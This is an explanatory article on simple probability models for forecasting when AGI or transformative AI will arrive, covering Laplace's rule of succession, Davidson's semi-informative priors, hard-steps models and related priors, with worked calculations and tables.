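# Hard-steps and first-success models of how difficult transformative AI will be

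## What does it mean to put a prior on the difficulty of building AGI?

Hard-steps and first-success models are simple probability models of how long a difficult undertaking will take. Forecasters apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Using these models requires very little knowledge of how such software might work. A forecaster starts with an opinion about how hard the task is, then updates it based on how much effort has been made without success.

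A prior is a degree of belief held before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the degree of belief held after seeing it. Giving AGI a 5% chance of arriving in some decade describes how confident a reasonable person with certain information would be. A prior on the difficulty of AGI describes such a person's beliefs about how much work AGI will take, formed before looking at how the work has gone.

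### A forecaster in isolation

Davidson (2021) frames the problem as a thought experiment in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people take as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power are devoted to AI, and that no one has built AGI yet. In 2021, how likely should this person think it is that AGI will arrive by a given later year?

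Davidson also lets the isolated forecaster know that a scientific field set out in 1956 to build AGI, that science and engineering have a strong record over the past few centuries, that most experts think AGI is possible in principle, and that AGI would probably have a massive effect on society. The forecaster may not use what AI researchers have achieved or the methods they used, estimates of how far the field has progressed toward AGI or how much computing power AGI would need, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, or researchers' own guesses about dates. Davidson even excludes the observation that current systems are too weak for AGI to arrive within two or three years.

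The prior does not rest entirely on what was known in 1956, because the evidence that experts think AGI feasible comes from a survey published in 2017. Davidson also notes a possible objection that an observer in 1956 might have seen AI as a young branch of computer science, possibly a fad, rather than a field on a par with physics or chemistry.

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of the same work, Davidson justifies leaving out so much information with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between inside and outside views. A forecaster taking the inside view maps out the steps to AGI and estimates how long each will take, which goes wrong if the steps are wrong. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores the steps and looks at how long comparable projects have taken. Davidson treats the outside view as a starting point, which inside-view evidence can then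 push up or down. Someone who starts at 5%, for example, can then consider whether the state of the technology justifies a higher or lower number.

Such a prior is only useful when the evidence it excludes leaves real doubt. In Davidson's example, a prior over the release date of a company's next phone is useless once the company has announced the date. AI is a less clear-cut case, and Davidson grants that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important of all.

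### Learning from failure

The forecaster quantifies each year's evidence by dividing the effort to build AGI into trials. A trial is one unit of effort that might have produced AGI, such as a year of research or a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Every trial that ends without AGI counts as a failure.

Suppose each year of research is one trial, and AGI is either fairly easy, with a 1 in 10 chance of success each year, or very hard, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. These numbers are chosen only for easy arithmetic. A forecaster who cannot tell which is true gives each possibility a prior of 50%. The chance of success in the first year is then the average of the two yearly chances, about 5%.

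Ten years go by without success. If AGI were easy, a run of ten failures would have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If it were hard, the probability would be 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(easy, given ten failures) = (0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.26

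Belief in the easy hypothesis has dropped from 50% to 26%. It remains substantial because ten failures in a row would not be very surprising even if the hypothesis were true. The chance of success in year 11 is now 0.26 × 1/10 + 0.74 × 1/1,000, or about 2.7%, roughly half of what it was at the start. This is the hazard rate, the chance of success in the next period given that there has been none so far.

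Over those ten years, our belief about the yearly chance of building AGI changed, but the chance itself stayed fixed at either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, also separates the constant chance of success from our belief about it in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report.

| Failures so far | Belief that AGI is easy | Chance of success in the next year, given those failures | Chance of first success in that same year, judged at the outset |
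|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.07% |

The two right-hand columns answer questions that sound alike. One can ask in 1956 how likely it is that AGI will first appear in year 11. Or one can wait until year 11 begins, see that there is still no AGI, and ask how likely it is to appear before the year is out. Davidson calls the 1956 answer the unconditional probability and the later answer the conditional one. A simple product connects them:

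unconditional probability for year n = probability that all earlier years fail × hazard rate in year n

In the example the first ten years all fail with a probability of 67%, and 67% of 2.7% is 1.8%.

The unconditional probabilities fall over time for two reasons. First success can come in year 11 only if the first ten years fail, and those failures would also lead the forecaster to think the task is harder. If the forecaster knew from the start that the chance of success was 10% each year, only the first reason would apply. The hazard rate would stay at 10% after every failure, but the chance at the start of first success coming in year 11 would still be only 3.5%.

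Confusing the two kinds of probability leads to misreadings of published forecasts. When Davidson gives a probability of AGI "by 2036", the figure is conditional on there having been none by the end of 2020. It is not the probability that people at Dartmouth should have assigned to AGI arriving in those same sixteen years. It is also a mistake to forecast a longer period by multiplying today's hazard rate by the number of years. After ten failures in the example, the chance of success in the next ten years is about 18%, not ten times 2.7%, partly because each further failure would lower the rate again.

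### Difficulty as odds and difficulty as effort

People who call AGI difficult may mean that any given year of work is unlikely to produce it, or that it will take a great deal of work in total. In these models the two are equivalent, because a lower chance of success each year means a longer expected wait. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10, the chance of having succeeded passes one half in the seventh year. If it is 1 in 1,000, that takes 693 years.

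A forecaster can also start with beliefs about total effort by saying how likely it is that AGI will take exactly one year, exactly two years, and so on. The hazard rate for any year is then the probability assigned to that year divided by the probability that AGI takes at least that long. So a complete set of beliefs about total effort determines the odds of success at every trial, and vice versa.

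A prior on the difficulty of AGI has to include both how hard AGI probably is and how sure the forecaster is of that judgement. In the example, the forecaster is split evenly between a yearly chance of success of 1 in 10 and one of 1 in 1,000, so the chance of success in the first year is about 5%. If the chance were known to be 5% every year, success would become more likely than not by year 14. For this forecaster it takes until year 33, because half of the prior is on a yearly chance so low that success would probably take centuries.

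Davidson uses this equivalence to answer the obvious objection that research is nothing like a series of identical coin tosses. One can drop the coin tosses and start from the probability distribution over the total years, researchers or computing power needed. This answers the literal objection but leaves open whether the distribution that repeated tosses produce is sensible. It is clearly not sensible for the earliest years, because the model makes the first year of research the most likely to produce AGI.

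### One breakthrough or several

A first-success model assumes that trials repeat, each with the same unknown chance of success, until one works, as in the example above. Each failure lowers the estimate of that chance, so the hazard rate is highest at the start and then declines. The best-known model of this kind, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the first trial a one-half chance of success. Davidson's report largely tries to keep the model structure but replace that starting probability.

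A hard-steps model requires several successes, one after another. The idea comes from the study of evolution. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) trace it to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that humans could evolve only after life had passed through certain intermediate steps. Carter called a step easy if its average waiting time was short compared with the time available, which he took to be the lifetime of the Sun. Easy steps almost always happen, so a calculation can leave them out. A step is hard if its average waiting time is a large part of the time available or exceeds it. Mills and colleagues doubt that human evolution involved any hard steps.

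When steps must come in order, early failure can raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of success in the coming year. Suppose that AGI needs two breakthroughs, that the second cannot come before the first, that each has a known chance of 1 in 10 per year once work on it can begin, and that both cannot happen in the same year. (These steps would not be hard in Carter's sense if decades were available, but they show the direction of the effect.) Success is impossible in the first year and has a 1 in 100 chance in the second. If AGI has still not arrived when year 11 begins, the hazard rate, meaning the chance of success that year given no success so far, is about 5%. The isolated forecaster, who hears only that AGI has not arrived, is more hopeful after ten years of failure because the first breakthrough has probably happened by then.

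Ten years without AGI thus halve the hazard rate in the one-breakthrough example but raise it from zero to 5% in the two-breakthrough example. The second example assumes that the forecaster knows the odds of each step, which a real forecaster would not. When the odds are uncertain, years without AGI are also evidence that the steps are hard, as in a first-success model. This evidence lowers the hazard rate, while the chance that some steps have been completed raises it. When Davidson simulated sequences of steps of unknown difficulty, the yearly chance of AGI started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined.

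### AGI and transformative AI

Forecasts in this field concern two milestones: AGI, which is defined by its abilities, and transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. Davidson defines AGI as a single program or a collection of narrower ones that can together do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

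Because that definition leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could drive the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. AI could meet this definition without the full range of human abilities. For example, a system that sped up science enormously but could do little else might qualify.

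The bar for "transformative" AI is higher than the everyday sense of the word suggests. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judged that AI's effects at the time, including mass surveillance, fell far short of that standard.

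The main works do not all forecast the same milestone. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Davidson chose 2036 as a target year to allow comparison with that estimate, but forecast AGI, with a central estimate of about 8%. The two figures are compatible because AGI would very probably be transformative, but other kinds of AI could be too, so transformative AI should be at least about as likely as AGI by any date. Karnofsky had also spent many hours discussing recent progress with AI researchers, which the isolated forecaster may not do. Ajeya Cotra also forecast transformative AI, based on the computing power of the brain, an approach Epoch AI contrasts with Davidson's.

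AGI and transformative AI (TAI) are easily confused. Epoch AI's guide correctly explains that Davidson forecasts AGI, but then lists the resulting probabilities under the heading "TAI". This may matter little for models this coarse, since Davidson admits that the judgements behind the inputs are too rough to reflect a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI. The hard-steps literature is about the evolution of creatures like us, and its papers variously take the end point to be intelligent observers, *Homo sapiens*, or a species that builds radio telescopes.

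## What does Laplace's rule say about AGI, and why does it start at one half?

The forecaster in the earlier example had to pick two candidate values for the yearly chance of success, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Laplace's rule of succession removes that choice by allowing any value between 0 and 1 and treating every value as equally likely before the first trial. Anyone applying it to AGI only has to decide what counts as a trial and when the trials began.

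### The sunrise problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated the rule by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all someone knows about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. As Davidson points out, three sunrises hardly justify certainty about a fourth, yet using the share of past days on which the sun rose would give a probability of 100%.

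Laplace assumed instead that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising every day. The prior over p is uniform, so p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. If we knew p, the chance of N sunrises in a row would be pᴺ. Since we do not, we average pᴺ over all values of p from 0 to 1, which gives 1/(N + 1). By the same calculation, N + 1 sunrises in a row have a probability of 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance of one more sunrise after N of them:

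P(sunrise tomorrow | N sunrises so far) = (N + 1) / (N + 2)

After three sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a 4/5 chance of another, and after a thousand it gives 1,001/1,002. In general, after S successes in T trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1)/(T + 2). Every AGI trial so far has failed, so after n trials the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

This last result also has a proof without calculus. Suppose p is a random point between 0 and 1, each trial gets its own random point, and a trial succeeds if its point falls below p. After n failures, p must be the lowest of n + 1 points. The next trial succeeds only if its point is lower than p, which makes it the lowest of n + 2. Any of those n + 2 points was equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1/(n + 2).

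Another way to remember the rule is to pretend that two trials took place before the real ones, one a success and one a failure. The formula is then the share of successes among all trials, real and virtual. Davidson credits this idea of virtual observations to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

### Where the one half comes from

Before any trials, n is zero, so the formula gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success. This first-trial probability equals the mean of the uniform prior, because the chance of success in a trial is the average of p over its possible values.

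The initial probability of one half falls with each failure, to 1/3 after one, 1/4 after two and 1/12 after ten. By contrast, the chance of heads for a coin known to be fair stays at 50% even after a run of tails.

Laplace's rule starts at one half because its uniform prior stays the same if we swap "success" and "failure", and any prior with that property has a mean of one half. Before the first year of research, the rule therefore gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving that year. That may be reasonable for someone who has no idea what "success" and "failure" refer to, but the isolated forecaster knows that success means building a machine that can do nearly all human cognitive work.

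Statisticians have other priors for expressing ignorance, and the best known also treat success and failure symmetrically. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, reflecting the view that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Like Laplace's rule, it starts at one half, but it has only half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so real failures outweigh them sooner. After n failures, it gives the next trial a 1/(2n + 2) chance of success, which is 1/4 after the first failure.

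The Haldane prior goes further in the same direction by using no virtual observations. It sets the chance of success equal to the share of past successes, which is the naive answer to the sunrise problem. After a single failed year of research, it would put the chance of ever building AGI at zero.

### AGI after 64 failures

Davidson first applies Laplace's rule with one trial per calendar year, starting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66, or about 1.5%. To forecast a longer period, we multiply the chances of failure in each year, remembering that every further failure lowers the hazard rate. For the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 the product is

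65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%. (Davidson's printed product runs one factor too far, to 81/82. That would give a 21% chance of success, but Davidson rounds the product to 0.8 and so reports 20%.) The same cancellation gives a formula for any period:

P(success within the next m trials | n failures) = m / (n + m + 1)

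Laplace's rule gives a 100/165, or 61%, chance of AGI in the hundred years from 2021 to 2120. If the years through 2026 also count as failures, there are 70 failures, and the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is 10/81, or 12%.

These figures depend heavily on the start date. As of the end of 2020, counting from 1800 gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, while counting from 2000 gives 43%. Davidson reports these results but doesn't trust them, because both assume a first-trial probability of one half.

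A forecaster who wants a prior that assumes nothing still has to choose between Laplace's and the Jeffreys prior, and that choice also affects the forecast. After 64 failures, the Jeffreys prior gives a 1/130 chance of success in the next year and about 11% over the sixteen years to 2036, roughly half of Laplace's figures.

### The first objection: half the probability in the first year

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. Yet it was common knowledge in 1956 that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule would have given a 10/11 (91%) chance of success within the first ten years, and the Jeffreys prior does little better, at 82%.

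The 64 failures since 1956 have corrected only part of the early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. A sensible forecaster would also doubt it because projects like this usually take a long time. Accounting for that means lowering the first-trial probability, which also lowers the forecast for 2036.

The record of 64 straight failures fits Laplace's rule badly, because at the outset the rule would have given it a probability of only 1/65, or about 1.5%. The same record would have been unremarkable under a prior that made slow progress likely.

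In March 2021, the forecaster Nuño Sempere pushed back on the objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a summary of the work appeared as Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He replied that the founders of the field had themselves been "gloriously optimistic". In their proposal, they asked for ten people for two months and predicted a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

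Davidson doubted that the founders would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and over 90% within ten, and thought those numbers too high in any case. In a list of some of the best examples of fast technological progress, the average milestone took more than 50 years, and the list left out projects that failed. Davidson accepted the founders' optimism as a reason for a somewhat higher first-trial probability. Their proposal is weak evidence for setting it at one half, though, because they promised a significant advance on at least one of several problems, which is far short of AGI.

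Sempere also asked whether Laplace's 20% was too high. If AGI is ruled out before 2028, the rule gives about 10% for 2036, close to Davidson's central estimate of 8%. Davidson answered that the 8% was conditional only on there being no AGI by the end of 2020. Ruling out AGI through 2028 would cut it to about 4%, so Laplace's figure would still be more than twice as high.

Davidson may have counted the same evidence twice. Sempere suggested that we call AGI highly ambitious because 65 years of work have not produced it. If so, a forecaster who starts with a low probability because AGI is ambitious, and then updates on the 65 years, is using those years twice. Davidson replied that AGI could fairly have been called highly ambitious in 1956, since it would allow the automation of nearly all labour. But Davidson also admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced the choice of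 starting values, which would make them too low. Nobody choosing a prior for 1956 today can entirely set aside what happened next. This affects how far below one half the starting value should be, but one half was still implausible given what people knew in 1956.

### The second objection: the length of a trial

The choice of one year as a trial was arbitrary. With two-year trials, the first ten years contain five trials, and the chance of AGI in that decade is 5/6, or 83%. With monthly trials, the decade contains 120 trials, and the chance is 120/121, or 99%. The answers differ only because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is, so monthly trials imply a 50% chance of AGI in the first month.

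Sempere's reply was that the problem fades. Using days or years made almost no difference to the forecast for 2036, because by then there had been a great many failures on either count. Davidson agreed, but added that trial length stops mattering only once enough time has passed that Laplace's rule strongly expects AGI to exist already. The formula above shows that both were right:

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years, judged in 1956 | No AGI in the first 64 years, judged in 1956 | AGI by 2036, after 64 years without it |
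|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 1.5% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The forecasts in the last column agree to within half a percentage point. But the middle column shows that the actual history was very unlikely under every version of the rule, and it becomes less likely as the trials get shorter. Davidson concludes that the length of a trial and the first-trial probability have to be chosen together. For example, if a year of research has a small chance of success, the first month should get about a twelfth of that chance.

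Sempere's reply applies only to dividing the same quantity into smaller or larger trials. Laplace's rule gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036 if each trial is a year of work by one researcher instead of a calendar year, because the number of researchers has grown so quickly that many of the trials are still to come.

### A version that needs no trials

Time does not divide naturally into trials, which is a problem in forecasting many things besides AGI. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, illustrates the problem with two imaginary seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a region for ten years and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. One treats a decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they started with different priors, the first giving a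 quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/11.

The proposed solution is to keep cutting time into shorter trials and see where the answer settles. Suppose T years have passed without success and we want the chance of t more. Divide the T years into N trials, so that the next t years contain Nt/T of them. By Laplace's rule, the chance that all of these fail is

(N + 1) / (N + Nt/T + 1)

As N grows, the added ones stop mattering and the N's cancel, which leaves

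P(no success in the next t years | none in the past T years) = 1 / (1 + t/T) = T / (T + t)

For the seismologists, this gives exactly one half. For AGI, after 64 years without success, it gives an 80% chance of failure over the next 16 years and a 20% chance of success. The last column of the table approaches that 20%.

Sevilla and Erdil also ask what an ignorant prior over the rate of events should look like. They require that the prior stay the same whether one measures the rate per month or per year. The only prior that meets this condition gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so the range from 1 to 10 per century gets as much weight as the range from 10 to 100. Because there are infinitely many such ranges, the total weight is infinite and the prior is not a proper probability distribution.

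That does no harm once an event has occurred, because the data then rule out both extremely low and extremely high rates. But if no event has occurred, as with AGI, the data don't rule out extremely low rates, and the calculation gives a 100% chance that the event will not happen in any future period. The Haldane prior fails in the same way. To get a usable answer, Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success, which brings back T/(T + t). The requirement that units should not matter is therefore not enough to produce the 20% for AGI. That figure also depends on the virtual success, which they describe as an artificial way of making low rates unlikely.

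Another argument for the formula comes from a weak form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more prior weight to simpler computer programs. The argument uses only programs that print some number k of zeros and then switch to ones, each with a prior weight of about 1/k². After a long run of zeros, the chance that the run continues is the same as the formula gives. This argument assumes that a one will eventually appear. Without that assumption, the program that prints zeros forever gains weight as the run goes on.

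The choice of prior matters less when events have already occurred, as with large earthquakes in Chile. Based on the dates of the last three, the unit-free prior gives a 62% chance of another before 2030, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Based on fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, the unit-free prior gives 56% and Laplace's rule, now with yearly trials, gives about 60%. AGI forecasts have no such data to bring the estimates from different priors closer together.

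The time-invariant formula resolves Davidson's second objection but not the first. The forecast no longer depends on an arbitrary trial length, but in the early days it depends just as strongly on how recently the count began. One year after the Dartmouth workshop, the formula would have given a 91% chance of AGI in the next ten years. One month after, it would have given 99%. Laplace's rule gave the same percentages for the first decade with yearly and monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil accept this limitation and advise against the formula when the observed period is much shorter than the forecast period. They call Davidson's approach a solid choice when there is background information to use.

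### Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast

In another early use of this mathematics, Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013) tried to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work was left, rather than when AGI would arrive. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their comparison with an aircraft, in which they predict when AI will start "taxiing to the runway" instead of when it will take off.

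This choice of event suits a model that uses so little information. Once the remaining steps are clear, a forecaster can estimate them directly and has little need to count past failures. Until then, the count may be among the best evidence available. Davidson suggests something similar for projects with obvious precursors. For example, we can rule out a large civilisation on Mars in the near future because no preparations have begun, so a model of this kind is better used to predict when they will begin.

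For the time until taxiing begins, Fallenstein and Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a very long wait falls as a power of its length. If the event has not happened by time T, the chance that it has still not happened by a later time x is

P(X > x | X > T) = (T/x)^α

where X is the total waiting time and a larger α makes long waits less likely. With α equal to 1 this is the time-invariant rule. The chance that the event comes before the elapsed time doubles is 1 − 2^(−α), which is one half when α is 1 and 29% when α is one half. Davidson's text misprints this expression as 1 − α/2, which is correct when α is 1 but would give 75% when α is one half.

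Fallenstein and Mennen gave three justifications for the Pareto distribution. One is that applying Laplace's rule to an unknown constant hazard rate leads to the formula above. Another is a connection with stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent quantities that follow them are added together. All stable distributions except the normal distribution have Pareto-like tails.

The remaining justification is dimensional analysis, the study of how quantities depend on their units. If the time already elapsed is the only length of time we know anything about, the chance that the wait grows to some multiple of its present length can depend only on that multiple. The chance that it grows sixfold must also equal the chance that it doubles times the chance that it then triples. A power law is the only kind of smooth curve that meets both conditions.

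Davidson objects to this property because it implies that the chance of success in the next year, after one year of failure, is the same as the chance of success in the next 30 years, after 30 years of failure. The first chance should be far lower, because even before anyone started we had reason to expect a long project. The dimensional argument's premise is false, since experience with other research gives us at least a rough idea of how long such projects take. Davidson does accept the property once a project has taken far longer than anyone expected and its failures have become the main reason for doubt.

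An AI-generated abstract of the paper reports a 13% chance that taxiing will begin within 30 years, and a 20% chance that it will begin between 40 and 90 years out. No single Pareto distribution can give both figures. With α equal to 1 and 57 years elapsed from 1956 to 2013, the distribution gives 20% for the second period but 34% for the first, so the 13% is probably an error.

The practical conclusion does not depend on that number. MIRI quotes the paper as recommending much greater emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would suggest. With 57 years elapsed and α equal to 1, the median wait is another 57 years, but there is a 15% chance that the event comes within the first ten. Under a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years, that chance is only about 1%. However, the model gives the next ten years a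 high probability for the same reason it made the first years after Dartmouth look so promising, so the 15% is only as credible as the assumption that we had no prior reason to expect a long wait.

### Will it last as long again?

Many people know this mathematics as the rule of thumb that what has lasted Y years will probably last about Y more. In the time-invariant formula, T/(T + t) equals one half when t equals T. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives almost the same result. After n failures, the chance of a success within the next n + 1 trials is one half, so after 64 years without AGI, there is an even chance of AGI within the next 65 years.

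The rule of thumb is true only of the median wait, though people often state it as an average. Under Laplace's rule the average remaining wait is infinite, because the prior gives some weight to chances of success so small that it would take almost forever.

The result also depends on assuming one virtual success. With half a virtual success, as in the Jeffreys prior, Davidson says to expect about another 2Y years. That would be the expected wait if the yearly chance stayed at its current value, about 1 in 2Y. But further failures would lower that chance, so the median wait is longer, at about 3Y. For AGI at the end of 2020, that means roughly 190 more years instead of 65, although both priors are meant to express ignorance.

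An argument from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott also leads to the rule of thumb. If you observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, you are as likely to be in the first half as in the second, so there is an even chance that it will last at least as long again. A commenter called avturchin raised this argument under Davidson's forum post, and pointed out that the people asking when AGI will come are not spread evenly over time. If their number grows exponentially, a typical one lives only about one doubling time before AGI arrives, which would make AGI much closer. This reasoning requires us to regard ourselves as random draws from everyone who will ever ask the question, a strong assumption that Laplace's rule does not need. Sempere raised a separate concern that if an early AGI would have left nobody around to make forecasts, our not having seen one is weaker evidence than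 it seems.

Davidson tests the rule of thumb on a new building. Someone notices that it has been standing for about a month and guesses that it will stand for another month. The guess is absurd because we knew before this one was built that most buildings last far longer. Laplace's rule leaves out that kind of knowledge, so it will usually underestimate how long things last. But if a building has already stood much longer than we would have expected, its age becomes our main evidence, and "about as long again" is a fair estimate.

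Issa Rice disagrees with this reasoning in Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*. Rice thinks a forecast about a building should use evidence from all the other buildings we know about. A guess of one more month from someone who had never seen a building would be wrong but not unreasonable, because any other method would also go wrong with so little data.

Rice and Davidson agree about actual buildings, because both want to use what we know about other buildings. They disagree about how much of the problem comes from the rule and how much from the lack of data. For AGI, the answer depends on whether earlier research projects count as comparable cases, as other buildings do. None of them closely resembles AGI, which gives Rice's defence some support. But even without a close match, a forecaster in 1956 could have known that a machine able to do almost any human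 cognitive task was unlikely to be finished within a year.

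## How does a general first-success model learn from failure?

Davidson's alternative to Laplace's rule still assumes repeated trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success, p. It changes only the prior over p, which a forecaster now describes with a first-trial probability, 1/N, and a number of virtual successes, v. The value of v determines how firmly the forecaster sticks to the first-trial probability as failures come in. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2 and v is 1.

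### From two numbers to a forecast

The new prior is a beta distribution, one of a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Suppose the forecaster imagines v successes and w failures before the real trials begin. The weight on each value of p is then proportional to

p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(w − 1)

and the mean is v/(v + w), the share of imagined trials that succeed. For the mean to equal 1/N, w must be v(N − 1). With Laplace's numbers, v and w are both 1, so both exponents are zero and the curve is flat. Setting v and w to one half gives the Jeffreys prior.

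Failure changes a beta distribution in a very simple way. A trial fails with probability 1 − p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by 1 − p. This adds one to w and leaves v alone, which means the result is another beta distribution. After n failures, w has grown to v(N − 1) + n, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is the new mean:

v / (v + v(N − 1) + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

The denominator starts at N and grows by 1/v with each failure. Davidson was not the first to extend Laplace's rule this way. Davidson also points out that 1/N closely matches what Carnap called logical width, the fraction of possibilities in which a proposition is true.

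With one virtual success, the hazard rate after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance that the next m trials all fail is a product in which almost everything cancels:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Subtracting this from one gives

P(success within the next m trials | n failures) = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Before any trials have failed, n is zero and the chance of success within m trials is m/(N − 1 + m). This equals one half when m is N − 1, so the median wait is N − 1 trials. A forecaster who gives the first trial a 1/100 chance of success therefore gives success within 99 trials a 50% chance.

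We can also work out the chance, judged at the outset, that the first success comes at exactly trial n. With one virtual success it is

(N − 1) / ((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1))

Statisticians call this a beta-geometric distribution. The probability is highest at the first trial and, when N is large, falls to about a quarter of that value by the median.

Switching from yearly to monthly trials while keeping the median wait fixed multiplies N − 1, n and m by twelve, so the forecast stays the same. The formula is Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule with N − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones.

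### AGI with a starting chance of 1 in 300

Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300 per calendar year, which comes from comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. With one virtual success, a forecaster in 1956 would have expected a median wait of 299 years and given AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century. (Epoch AI's guide mistakenly gives the central first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually the resulting forecast for 2036. Starting at 4% would have led to a forecast of 15%.)

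By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/364, or 0.27%. The chance of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036 was

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures. The yearly chance is then 1/370, and the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

Both forecasts have the same denominator because each year that passes without AGI moves from the years ahead to the failures.

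The forecast for 2036 drops by more than a third between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, from 4.22% to 2.64%, almost entirely because fewer years are left. After only 64 failures, a ten-year period would have had a 10/373 chance of success, or 2.68%. The shorter window therefore lowers the forecast from 4.22% to 2.68%, and the six extra failures lower it only to 2.64%. The chance of AGI within the next sixteen years barely changes, from 4.22% at the end of 2020 to 4.16% at the end of 2026.

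For the same dates, Laplace's rule gives 20% and 12%. The shorter window again explains most of the fall, but the six extra failures have a larger effect than in the previous case. They lower the chance of AGI within sixteen years from 19.8% to 18.4%.

Six failures hardly change the yearly chance of success in Davidson's model, but they postpone the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not. Each failed year adds a year to the median remaining wait, so the median date moves two years later. In 1956 the median wait was 299 years, which put the date at 2255. At the end of 2026 it is 369 years, which puts the date at 2395.

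### When failure tells us little

The lower the starting probability of success, the less a given number of failures reduces it. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, the ten dry days lower that estimate to 1/12, but if they started at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60. The median wait for rain goes up by ten days in both cases, from 1 to 11 in the first and from 49 to 59 in the second.

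The table shows the same effect for AGI, with one virtual success and trials starting in 1956.

| First-trial probability | No AGI in the first 64 years, judged in 1956 | AGI in the first 16 years, judged in 1956 | AGI by 2036, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 25% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
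| 1/300 | 82% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The third and fourth columns both cover sixteen years of research, so the difference between them shows how much each forecaster's estimate changes after 64 failures. Someone who started with Laplace's rule cuts the estimate from 94% to 20%. Someone who started at 1/1000 barely changes it, because they already thought 64 years would very probably pass without AGI.

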